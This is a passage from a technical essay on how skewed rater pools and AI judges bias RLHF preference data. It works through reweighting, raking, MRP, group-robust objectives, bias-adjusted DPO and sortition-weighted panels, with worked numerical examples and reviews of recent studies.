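In referral chains, the influence of the first recruits fades from wave to wave. Repeated training is more like repeated screening, in which each round multiplied the ratio of A to B by 1.5. Each round of training likewise multiplies the odds of y to y′, but by 25. Restarting from the original model prevents these factors from accumulating, and new labels from people outside the pool would do what adverts do in recruitment.

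### AI judges and earlier raters' preferences

If an AI judge learned from the 70% A pool and reproduces the pool's vote share, it will favour y in 58% of its labels, however many it supplies. If it instead always picks the answer it scores higher, it will favour y in every label, which strengthens the preference before the new model's training begins. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that treating AI judgements as unbiased substitutes for human ones can misalign the trained model.

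Earlier labels can influence a judge through its instructions as well as its training. Developers often show a judge a few examples with the verdicts filled in. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of acceptances among those verdicts. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20–30 percentage points above the human consensus. With an equal skew towards rejection, the judge stayed close to the consensus, accepting 58.0% of answers in one test where people accepted 56.5%.

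A model easily picks up ordinary stylistic preferences from the judge used to train it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two models from different families, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, were trained with DPO on labels from the same reward model. In the paper's examples, both then wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraphs.

Judges can also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the text they are judging. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write lists of invented words or numbers while a judge scored them. The judge was a version of the same model that the researchers had made to prefer a certain animal. Training on the scores alone moved the first model's preference towards that animal in 17 of 48 settings. The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two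 animals' names by about 7%, and the animals the model named when asked hardly changed. The researchers detected no effect with judges from another model family. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that choices between pairs of answers can carry a judge's preference in a similar way, and that in some cases a second round strengthened it. The researchers derived those choices from the probabilities the judge assigned to each answer, and explored written verdicts only in a preliminary way.

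Researchers planted the preference in both studies, so neither shows how much of a human pool's taste would pass through a judge. The studies suggest that using a judge from a different model family would block the hidden route, but it wouldn't block the visible one, as the longer answers from Gemma and Llama show. A taste for y over y′ is visible in the answers, so such a judge wouldn't block it.

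*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself, by a model it was derived from or that was derived from it, or by another model in the same family. This bias is the closest parallel to homophily in referral. A developer who uses one family of models to write the training data and to judge the results is in much the same position as a vendor whose raters recruit their former colleagues.

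Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combined several AI judges and found that this reduced the biases peculiar to each one but not those they shared. If all the judges learned from pools that were mostly A, they would agree on y. The method also discards the answers on which the judges disagree most, so it could discard those where a single judge that had learned from a different pool would have made a difference.

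## Reweighting the raters you have

Training can turn a small skew in the labels into a large one, so it is best to correct the skew before training starts. Recruiting new raters takes time and money. It is cheaper to keep the existing labels and give more weight to raters from underrepresented groups, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey.

Suppose 1,000 raters, 700 from A and 300 from B, each compare y with y′ once, and the target population is half A and half B. A rater's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

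weight for A = 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714

weight for B = 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.667

The 700 members of A now count as 500 people, and so do the 300 members of B. The weighted share of labels favouring y is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50, which matches the population, and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.32 to zero.

### From traits to a weighted loss

Choosing which groups to weight is harder than calculating the weights. Weighting by a trait reduces bias only if the trait is related both to who joins the pool and to which answers people prefer. If A and B had the same preferences, the weights above would only make the average noisier. The useful traits also vary with the question. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, raters' politics affected their ratings of emotional awareness but not of toxicity, so weighting by politics could have corrected only the emotional awareness ratings.

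The developer also needs each group's share of the population, usually from a census or a large survey, and has to ask raters about the same traits in the same words. The correction is weaker if raters misreport their traits. If 10% of the members of A say they belong to B, the developer counts 630 raters in A and 370 in B, and the weighted share is 0.54, which leaves nearly half of the original error of 0.08.

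Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because it leans more heavily on fewer people. Kish's formula for unequal weights measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 × 0.714² + 300 × 1.667²), or 840. Losing the equivalent of 160 raters is worthwhile to remove an error of eight points. The loss grows steeply as the pool becomes more lopsided. If the pool is 95% A, the weights are 0.526 and 10, and the effective sample size is about 190, because half of the estimate depends on 50 people. At 99% A, it is about 40.

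Survey statisticians often limit this loss by trimming, or capping the largest weights. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population but only two of the 1,000 raters. Those two raters each get a weight of 25, which reduces the effective sample size to 464. Capping their weights at 5 raises it to 966 and cuts the standard error from 2.3 percentage points to 1.6, but the group then counts for about 1% of the total instead of 5%. If the share of the group that prefers y differs from everyone else's by 40 percentage points, the cap adds a bias of 1.6 points and leaves the total error roughly unchanged. If the difference is 20 points, the cap reduces the total error.

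Trimming works badly when the high weights belong to a group that is large in the target population. In the pool that is 95% A, capping B's weights at 5 nearly doubles the effective sample size, to 372, but moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57.

The weights then enter the training loss:

weighted loss = sum of (w_i × average loss on rater i's comparisons) / sum of w_i.

Here w_i is rater i's weight. The loss is averaged within each rater first so that, before weighting, each rater counts equally, however many pairs they labelled. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses a loss of this form, though its weights come from a panel lottery. Weighting individual examples is also practical. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this for reward models and reports good results on real human preferences in a variety of settings.

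Weights affect the reward model only where labels pull it in different directions. If each pair has only one label, an exact fit requires an infinite reward gap whether the label's weight is 0.7 or 10. A developer should therefore stop training before the reward model memorises its labels, and check its predictions against weighted vote shares on held-out pairs.

Developers may also want to weight labels by quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving less weight to raters who answer inconsistently. This can shift the pool's opinions, just as dropping those raters can, and population weights based on age or education wouldn't undo the shift.

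The last step is to report how much precision remains. In the example, unequal weights multiply the variance by 1,000 / 840 = 1.19. If each rater labels 50 pairs and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, clustering multiplies it again by roughly 3.45. The 50,000 labels then hold about as much information as 12,200 independent ones.

### Four ways to match a population

Dividing population shares by pool shares is called post-stratification. It works well with one or two traits, but four traits with five categories each make 625 combinations, and a pool of 1,000 raters would leave many of them empty. Few censuses publish the population share of every combination, either.

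Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all of them. Suppose 100 raters include 50 young and 20 older members of group A, and 20 young and 10 older members of group B. The raters are 70% A and 70% young, while the population is 50% A and 40% young.

| | Young A | Older A | Young B | Older B |
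| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| After matching A and B | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After matching age | 20.7 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 |
| After matching A and B again | 21.4 | 28.6 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

After three steps, A makes up exactly half of the weighted pool, and young people make up 40.1%. Raking matches the totals for each trait but leaves the relationship between the traits as it was in the pool. If young members of A are much rarer in the population than in the weighted pool, raking won't correct that.

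Propensity weighting compares the pool with a reference sample, ideally a random one. The developer merges the two samples and estimates the probability p that a person with given traits is a rater. Each rater's weight is (1 − p) / p. If the reference sample has 500 people from each group, p is 700 / 1,200 for A and 300 / 800 for B, and the weights are 0.714 and 1.667 again. This method has the advantage that a regression can estimate p from many traits at once, including ones that no census records, such as how often people use chatbots, but both samples have to answer the same questions.

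Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, models the preferences instead of the participation. It first estimates the share favouring y in every combination of traits, pulling the estimates for small groups towards what the model predicts for similar people:

estimate = k × group's own average + (1 − k) × model's prediction, where k = n / (n + v).

Here n is the number of raters in the group, and v is the variance of individual answers divided by the variance of true preferences between groups. Suppose v is 24, the model predicts 0.58 for a group, and all four of its raters chose y. Then k is 4 / (4 + 24) = 0.14, and the estimate is 0.64 instead of 1. With 100 raters, k would be 0.81, and the estimate would depend mostly on the group's own answers. MRP then averages the group estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

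Statisticians call the first stage partial pooling. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to individual raters, who use a 0-to-100 scale in different ways. Liu and colleagues also connect differences between raters to hierarchical models of this kind. MRP yields a population share q for each pair, not a weight for each rater. A developer could train on q as a fractional label, with the loss −q × log σ(gap) − (1 − q) × log σ(−gap).

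| Method | What it requires | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-stratification | The population share of every combination of traits | There are one or two traits and plenty of raters in each combination |
| Raking | Population totals for each trait | There are several traits |
| Propensity weighting | A reference sample that answered the same questions | Important traits aren't in the census |
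| MRP | The population share of every combination, and a model of preferences | Many groups have only a few raters |

These methods often produce similar results when they use the same traits, so it is usually better to look for a more useful trait than a more advanced formula. A developer should also recalculate the weights for each batch of labels. Mercor, for example, changed its eligibility rules between May and December 2026, so weights from the spring wouldn't suit a pool recruited in the winter.

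### A test on Twitter users

Some evidence suggests that weighting works on real opinions. In *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) gave identical surveys to 2,001 people from a probability sample and 949 Twitter users in 2022, and analysed 1,972 and 822 of the responses, respectively. The Twitter users were younger and better educated, had lower incomes, and held more liberal views on a range of issues. Propensity weights reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

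Besides demographics, those weights included political ideology and what the paper calls techno/psychographics. Ideology very likely helped, because it is so closely related to political attitudes. There is no established equivalent for taste in chatbot answers, so a developer would have to invent one, for instance by asking both samples how much detail they like or how they feel about being corrected.

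The test was also favourable because the same sample supplied both the benchmark and the reference for the weights. A developer without such a sample would have to rely on census traits. Weighting also widens the margins of error, so a difference can stop being statistically significant without becoming much smaller.

### PAIR, a test on trained models

Pollard and colleagues adjusted survey estimates. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of correction carries through to a trained model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights, rounds them to whole numbers, and copies each label that many times.

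The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and took 12 real judgements of each, on whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people. If 60% of the real raters found a tweet offensive, for example, type A people might do so with probability 0.5 and type B people with probability 0.7. The researchers varied this shift from 0.05 to 0.30 in each direction and built four datasets for each value:

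| Dataset | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The copied labels add no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels per tweet in the adjusted dataset are equivalent to 8 independent ones, fewer than the 9 in the original.

The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa five times on each dataset and tested it on 500 tweets. They measured calibration as the average distance between the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the 12 original raters who thought it was. Calibration was worse with both unbalanced datasets than with the representative one, and it got worse as the two types diverged. With the adjusted dataset, it stayed close to the representative result however much the types differed.

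Accuracy hardly differed between the four datasets. Eckman and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which counts only yes-or-no labels, and a moderate error leaves most of those unchanged. If 80% of the population finds a tweet offensive and the model predicts 70%, it still labels the tweet offensive. Such errors matter in a preference model, because the policy's behaviour depends on the size of the reward gap. Accuracy alone could therefore hide both the skew and the benefit of correcting it.

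The adjustment did not clearly improve the results for hate speech. Only about 17% of the labels were positive, and when the types differed moderately, the models trained on representative data were the worst calibrated. When the researchers repeated the training and testing on tweets that had divided the original raters, with 40% to 60% saying yes, the adjustment seemed to help with both hate speech and offensive language.

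The simulation tested PAIR under ideal conditions. Rater type was the only cause of the skew, the researchers knew everyone's type, and the type B raters in the pool were a fair sample of all type B people. The researchers also drew each dataset only once, so the five training runs don't show how much the results depend on that draw.

### Errors that weights can't remove

Referral can easily break the last of those conditions. If members of A recruit most of the members of B, they may choose the ones most like themselves. Suppose the recruited members of B prefer y with probability 0.5, although members of B in general prefer it with probability 0.3. In the pool of 1,000, the shares are:

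unweighted: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

weighted: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60

true: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Weighting reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.10. The effective sample size is still 840 and the weighted demographics match the population exactly, so the usual report would not reveal the remaining error. Even this small improvement would barely show after training. By the formula for the optimal policy at β = 0.1, the model would produce y 99.7% of the time with an unweighted pool and 98% of the time with a weighted one, when the right figure is 50%.

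Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If the recruited members of B liked y even more than A does, say with probability 0.8, giving them more weight would move the share from 0.73 to 0.75. Giving less weight to raters with many contacts wouldn't fix this, because it corrects for how often people receive invitations, not for whom their friends prefer to invite. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey may have had a similar problem, since it still had a large error after weighting for education and race.

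The remedy is to record whatever distinguishes the recruited members of B from the rest. That trait might be a former employer or an online forum they use, but recording it helps only if someone thinks to ask about it and can find out how common it is in the population. A group with no raters can't be reweighted, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The developer can merge that group with a similar one or use MRP to predict its preferences, but both methods rely on assumptions about people who gave no ratings.

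Asking raters more questions also creates a privacy problem. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing the weights can raise the same concerns as releasing the traits. In the pool that is 95% A, a weight of 10 reveals that a rater belongs to B. A vendor could calculate the weights itself and keep the answers private, but it would still have to combine the rarest groups before releasing the weights.

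Weighting also requires knowing who gave each label. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove how much this matters in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assuming that everyone's rewards are weighted sums of the same fixed features and that there is no sampling error. If the developer can weight each rater separately on each comparison, it can recover any reward function for which the difference in reward between the two responses always falls between the raters' lowest and highest differences. If every rater must count equally, it can recover at most one reward function, however often each prompt appears.

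With the original groups, suitable weights can therefore produce any share between 0.3 and 0.7, while weighting every rater equally in the 70% A pool always gives 0.58. The result also applies to targets other than the vote share. When A prefers y with probability 0.9 and B with 0.3, the average of the two reward gaps is 0.675, and a pooled reward model would learn that gap if A had about 60% of the weight on that pair. The theorem guarantees that such weights exist, but finding them requires already knowing the groups' preferences.

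It also marks the limit of the method. In the pool where recruited members of B prefer y half the time, reweighting can produce any share from 0.5 to 0.7. The true share is 0.5, which reweighting can reach only by ignoring everyone in A.

### Weighting for the worst-served group

Reweighting raters to match the population still produces an average, which can serve a small group badly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness arises when the reward model merges everyone's preferences, and that corrections after deployment don't address this cause.

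*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different objective, which is to train the policy to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. Each group has its own reward model, and the groups can be inferred from raters' choices without demographic data. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In a test with raters simulated by GPT-4, it grouped all of them correctly after four rounds.

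The researchers first showed what a single reward model does to a minority. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose, the model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell below chance:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

They then compared the trained policies with the starting model. On the same pair of groups, the policy from the 10:1 pool won 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards, the policy from a balanced pool won 52%, and the MaxMin policy won 60% without doing worse by the majority's standards. Two other pairs of groups gave similar results, though all the tests used the same 50 prompts and GPT-4 did the judging.

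When groups' preferences are compatible, one policy can satisfy both. In a smaller experiment, the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones, and the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both. But when group A prefers answer y and group B prefers y′, no answer can satisfy both. The outcome then depends on how the groups' rewards are compared, which pairwise choices don't reveal. If A's rewards are 0.85 for y and 0 for y′, and B's are the reverse, the worse-off group does best when the policy gives each answer half the time, even if B is only a tenth of the population. If we subtract 1 from both of B's rewards, B's choices stay the same, but B is now always the worse-off group, so the policy almost always gives y′.

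Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this difficulty by comparing prediction errors, which depend only on reward gaps. Their method adapts DPO, raising a group's weight whenever the policy predicts its choices badly. In simulations, it served the worst-off group better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size, a method that has no effect when the groups are equally large but one is harder to learn. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, their method also reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted countries.

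However, a group can have a high prediction error because its members disagree, even if training hasn't neglected it. If they divide evenly on every question, their answers are impossible to predict, and the method may keep giving the group weight to no purpose. In these tests, the prompt also identified the group asking, so the policy could give different groups different answers, which is easier than finding one answer for all of them. Ramesh and colleagues add that their method has little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that concentrating on the worst case can lower average performance.

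Small groups are also hard to serve because they supply few labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. The paper's alternative uses the whole dataset to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's own labels only to estimate how much each feature matters. This resembles the partial pooling in MRP. The new method improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest gains when the minority was small.

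A less drastic option is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary weighting, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum as high as everyone can have is equivalent to protecting only the worst-off person. They tested this approach on estimated preferences for 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Under standard RLHF, some people did worse than if the system had chosen between answers at random. A minimum prevented that, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

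By choosing one of these objectives, the developer settles the earlier question of what to estimate, but doesn't get a better estimate of what the population prefers. These objectives can give a very small group as much say as a very large one, which may be right for a question about someone's safety but wrong for one about tone.

### A bias that every rater shares

If every group is biased in the same direction, reweighting cannot remove the bias. Suppose groups A and B each favour longer answers 73% of the time, only because length looks impressive. Any weighted average of the two groups' rates is then also 73%.

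Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tackle this case with bias-adjusted DPO. The developer names an attribute, such as length or formatting, and the method estimates how strongly each rater k favours it. When only y has the attribute, the model becomes

P(rater k prefers y) = σ(r(y) − r(y′) + θ_k),

where θ_k is that rater's bias. During training, a win that the bias explains teaches the policy less, and a win against the bias teaches it more.

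A developer can use the labels to estimate how raters' biases differ, but not their overall level. Raising every θ_k by 0.5 and lowering the reward for the attribute by 0.5 leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels fit equally well whether raters overrate long answers or long answers really are better. The developer has to choose the level, either by keeping the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, which is the default, or by setting a target rate. At β = 0.1, moving 0.5 from the bias to the reward would multiply the policy's odds of using the attribute by e⁵, or about 150.

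To test the method on a known bias, the researchers added signatures to answers, using names associated with women or men and with Black or White people. They simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. The starting models used each kind of name about half the time, but after ordinary DPO they used the favoured kinds 96% to 99% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. A version of group-robust training removed only 4% to 18%, because it relies on disagreement between groups and the groups mostly agreed.

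BA-DPO worked about as well with one bias term for the whole pool as with a separate term for each rater, so it doesn't require records of who supplied which label. The separate terms did recover each simulated rater's bias accurately, which could help a vendor audit its pool. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

The results were more modest with real raters. On MultiPref, DPO made answers 96 tokens longer with a small model and 68 tokens longer with a larger one. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase, though nobody knows how much of the increase came from bias. A method designed for length removed more of it, but its reward predicted the raters' choices less well when the answers differed in length, which suggests that it overcorrected.

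BA-DPO removes only the biases that the developer names, and it isn't a substitute for population weights. If the developer named whatever distinguishes y from y′, the method would treat A's and B's real tastes as errors and return the policy to where the starting model was.

### A sensitivity analysis

Since weights can't correct for what nobody recorded, a team should work out how large an unrecorded difference would change its conclusion. Take the pool in which recruited members of B prefer y with probability 0.5, and let d be the amount by which this exceeds the figure for all members of B. The population share is then

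0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.5 − d) = 0.60 − 0.5d.

| d | Population share favouring y | How often the optimal policy gives y at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 12% |

If the recruited members of B differ from the rest of B by more than 0.2, the policy favours the wrong answer. The ordinary margin of error, about 3.4 points with an effective sample of 840, does not account for this difference. The recruited members of A may also be unusual, so the team should repeat the calculation with a second difference for them.

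The team can judge whether a d of 0.2 is plausible by looking at observable differences within B. Suppose 75 of the 300 members of B came through adverts and prefer y with probability 0.35, while the 225 who came by referral prefer it with probability 0.55. If those who answered adverts are more typical, d is 0.15 and the population share is about 0.53. They may not be typical, but a gap of 0.20 between two routes into the same pool makes a d of 0.2 hard to rule out. The team can also leave out each recorded trait in turn and recalculate the weights. If dropping education moves the estimate by five points, an unrecorded trait could plausibly matter as much.

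The team can run these calculations on every kind of comparison it cares about, then retrain the reward model with the labels adjusted to the most extreme plausible values of d. It then needs new labels only for comparisons whose winner changes, and these must come from people recruited in a different way.

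## Recruiting a broader pool

When weighting can't make up for missing labels, a developer has to recruit raters whom its current channels don't reach. This section lists several ways to do this, ordered by how much control each gives the developer over who joins.

| Way of recruiting | Bias it removes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More vendors | Quirks of one vendor, such as its first hires or its screening test | Extra contracts, and possibly the same people twice |
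| Quotas | Wrong proportions on the traits that have quotas | Waiting for scarce groups to fill their places |
| A lottery under quotas | Recruiters' favourites, and the head start of early applicants | Finding many more volunteers than places |
| Seeds drawn at random | A skewed choice of first recruits | Access to a random sample, most of whom won't recruit anyone |
| Referral randomised by the researcher | Referrers' habit of picking people like themselves | Referrers have to hand over lists of contacts |
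| A probability sample | Self-selection, apart from refusals | The highest price per person |

### More vendors and quotas

Some laboratories already use several vendors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect their data, quotes Anthropic's statement that it works with several data work platforms that manage its raters. A second vendor helps only if its raters differ from the first one's. If one pool is 70% A and another of the same size is 50% A, the combined pool is 60% A, and the error in the running example falls from 0.08 to 0.04. The error stays at 0.08 if both vendors advertise to the same freelancers and test them in the same way. Anthropic's early raters came from both Mechanical Turk and Upwork, yet all lived in the United States, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

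Quotas set the proportions during recruitment. The developer stops accepting members of A at 500 and keeps recruiting until there are 500 members of B. Weighting a pool of 700 members of A and 300 of B corrects the same imbalance but leaves the equivalent of only 840 raters, whereas the quota keeps all 1,000. However, a quota does not change who signs up within each group. If the members of B who sign up prefer y with probability 0.5, but members of B in general prefer it with probability 0.3, the balanced pool gives 0.60, the same wrong answer as weighting.

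Opinion surveys suggest that this problem is common. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared volunteer samples from three companies with samples from three panels that recruit by post from random addresses. The interviews covered 29,937 US adults in June and July 2021. The companies had filled quotas for age by gender, for race and ethnicity, and for education, as Enns, Goranson and colleagues point out, but their samples were still about half as accurate as those from the postal panels, with especially large errors for Hispanic adults and adults under 30. Pew runs one of the postal panels, so it wasn't neutral, and the interviews are now five years old. But a 2026 reading list from Langer Research Associates cites eight studies in which statistical adjustments didn't consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

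### Panels drawn by lottery

Filling a quota first come, first served favours people who hear about the work early. On Mechanical Turk, those were the workers who knew other workers. Choosing raters by lottery removes that advantage.

Sortition means choosing representatives by lot. Governments use it to select citizens' assemblies, in which residents study a policy question and make recommendations. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and a computer draws a panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. The quotas are necessary because some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others.

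It is hard to find any panel that satisfies several quotas at once. Older software added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection.

Their alternative, LEXIMIN, works out everyone's chances before the draw. It chooses a lottery over whole panels, each of which meets every quota. The chosen lottery gives the least likely volunteer the best possible chance, then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no further panel would help. In one assembly, 1,727 people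 volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The least likely volunteer had a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03% under the older program.

With two groups and one quota, each rater's chance of selection is simple to calculate. If a pool of 700 members of A and 300 of B supplies a panel of 100 from each group, a member of A has a 14.3% chance of selection and a member of B has a 33.3% chance. The second chance is 2.33 times the first, the same ratio as between the post-stratification weights, 1.667 for B and 0.714 for A. A developer could therefore keep everyone's labels and weight each one by its rater's chance of selection.

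### Democratic Preference Optimization

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tested both uses of the lottery. The researchers applied their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), to the 1,394 people who had supplied preferences to PRISM. To match the US adult population, they set quotas on seven traits (ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age), allowing each share to differ from its target by up to a tenth of the target value. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

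The Hard Panel is one panel of 145 people drawn by LEXIMIN, and its model was trained only on the 5,737 pairs they judged. The Soft Panel keeps all 57,750 pairs from all 1,394 raters but weights each rater by their probability of being drawn.

The two objectives agree on average, and the proof is short. Let L_i be the average loss on rater i's pairs, and π_i the probability that the lottery selects that rater. The Hard Panel's loss is the sum of L_i over its members, divided by 145. Rater i adds L_i / 145 to it if selected and nothing otherwise, which averages π_i × L_i / 145 over many draws. Adding up all the raters gives

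expected Hard Panel loss = (sum of π_i × L_i over all raters) / 145.

Every panel has 145 members, so the π_i also add up to 145. The right side is therefore the average of the raters' losses weighted by π_i, which is the loss that the Soft Panel minimises.

The researchers used DPO to train language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the models trained on the two panels with one trained on the full pool without weights, one trained on a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the United States, and the starting model before DPO. They tested the models on the 75 principles that Anthropic's researchers had derived from suggestions by about 1,000 US adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest models. A model's score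 is the average number of its four rivals that it beat per ranking.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and the Soft Panel beat it 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

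### Why the smaller panel won

The proof that the two objectives agree on average covers every panel the lottery could draw, but the researchers drew only one, and its 145 people may have been unusual. That could explain why a tenth of the data did so much better. The confidence interval for the 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) reflects how much the result might change with different questions, not with a different panel. The agreement across model sizes doesn't rule out an unusual panel either, because all three models learned from the same people.

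Training also repeated some datasets more than others. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full pool's pairs but about 20 through the Hard Panel's, which the researchers resampled to reach the same number of updates. In the table, the scores fall as the number of pairs rises. The starting model hadn't learned to hold a conversation, so extra training on the same examples might have improved its answers regardless of who supplied the labels.

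The researchers checked one version of this explanation. Training on the Hard Panel had moved the model's parameters about 15% further than training on the full pool, so they retrained the Hard Panel model with 2,200 updates, which made the two distances about equal. Its lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50. The larger parameter change therefore explains little of the result, but the shorter run still repeated each pair about 12 times. A better control would be to train a model in the same way on ratings from 145 people drawn at random without quotas. If such panels also beat the full pool about 62% of the time, the quotas would explain none of the advantage. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

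Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-5.2, also wrote the questions, and no people checked its rankings. Its repeated rankings of the same answers were largely consistent, but that doesn't show that Americans would have agreed with them.

The Hard Panel's quotas matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members had taken part in PRISM from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. It still beat the US subset 57.6% of the time on principles written by Americans. The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN may cover scarce groups better, but they haven't tested this. I doubt the panel won because it was a better sample of American opinion.

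The Soft Panel's 52.0% is a better measure of the effect of matching the population, because the Soft Panel model and the full-pool model learned from the same pairs, with the same number of updates, and moved almost the same distance. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the Soft Panel also stopped prolific raters from counting for more than others. The gain of two percentage points is small, but it required nothing beyond knowing the raters' demographics.

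The paper concludes that developers should enforce representativeness when they collect preferences, instead of correcting for a skewed pool later, but both of its methods select or reweight people who had already taken part. For an existing dataset, weighting usually wastes less data than selecting a balanced panel. For example, the largest balanced panel from 700 members of group A and 300 of group B has 600 people, while weighting the whole pool so that both groups count equally keeps the equivalent of 840.

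### Seeds drawn at random

A vendor that relies on referrals could at least choose its first recruits, or seeds, at random. *Respondent-Driven Sampling with Probability-Based Seeds* (Maslovskaya, Perfetti Villa and colleagues, 2026), a University of Essex working paper, describes an attempt to do this in a survey of people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom. The seeds came from the NatCen Opinion Panel, whose members a British research institute had recruited from random addresses. About half the seeds were in the target age group and the rest were older.

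The researchers invited 820 seeds, of whom 317 completed the survey and 183 agreed to recruit others. Only 49 brought in anyone who completed the survey. After a slow start, the researchers raised the payments from £5 to £10 and let each person invite five others instead of three. The survey then grew so fast that it exceeded its budget, and it closed with 2,229 recruits. About two-fifths of them had joined in a single weekend.

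Three seeds accounted for 91.8% of the recruits, and one alone for just over half. By Kish's formula, the 49 chains were about as varied a source as three chains of equal size. Randomly selecting 820 people therefore offered much less protection than it seemed to. If a population is split evenly between two groups, three random seeds will all come from the same group one time in four.

Fraud helped at least one chain grow. Someone had shared survey links on Reddit, where a post explained how to get past the age check. The researchers later asked all 2,047 recruits in the three large chains for their dates of birth. Of the 1,544 who replied, 46% gave a date that matched the age they had first reported, another 46% gave a date that implied a different age between 18 and 24, and 7.5% were outside that range.

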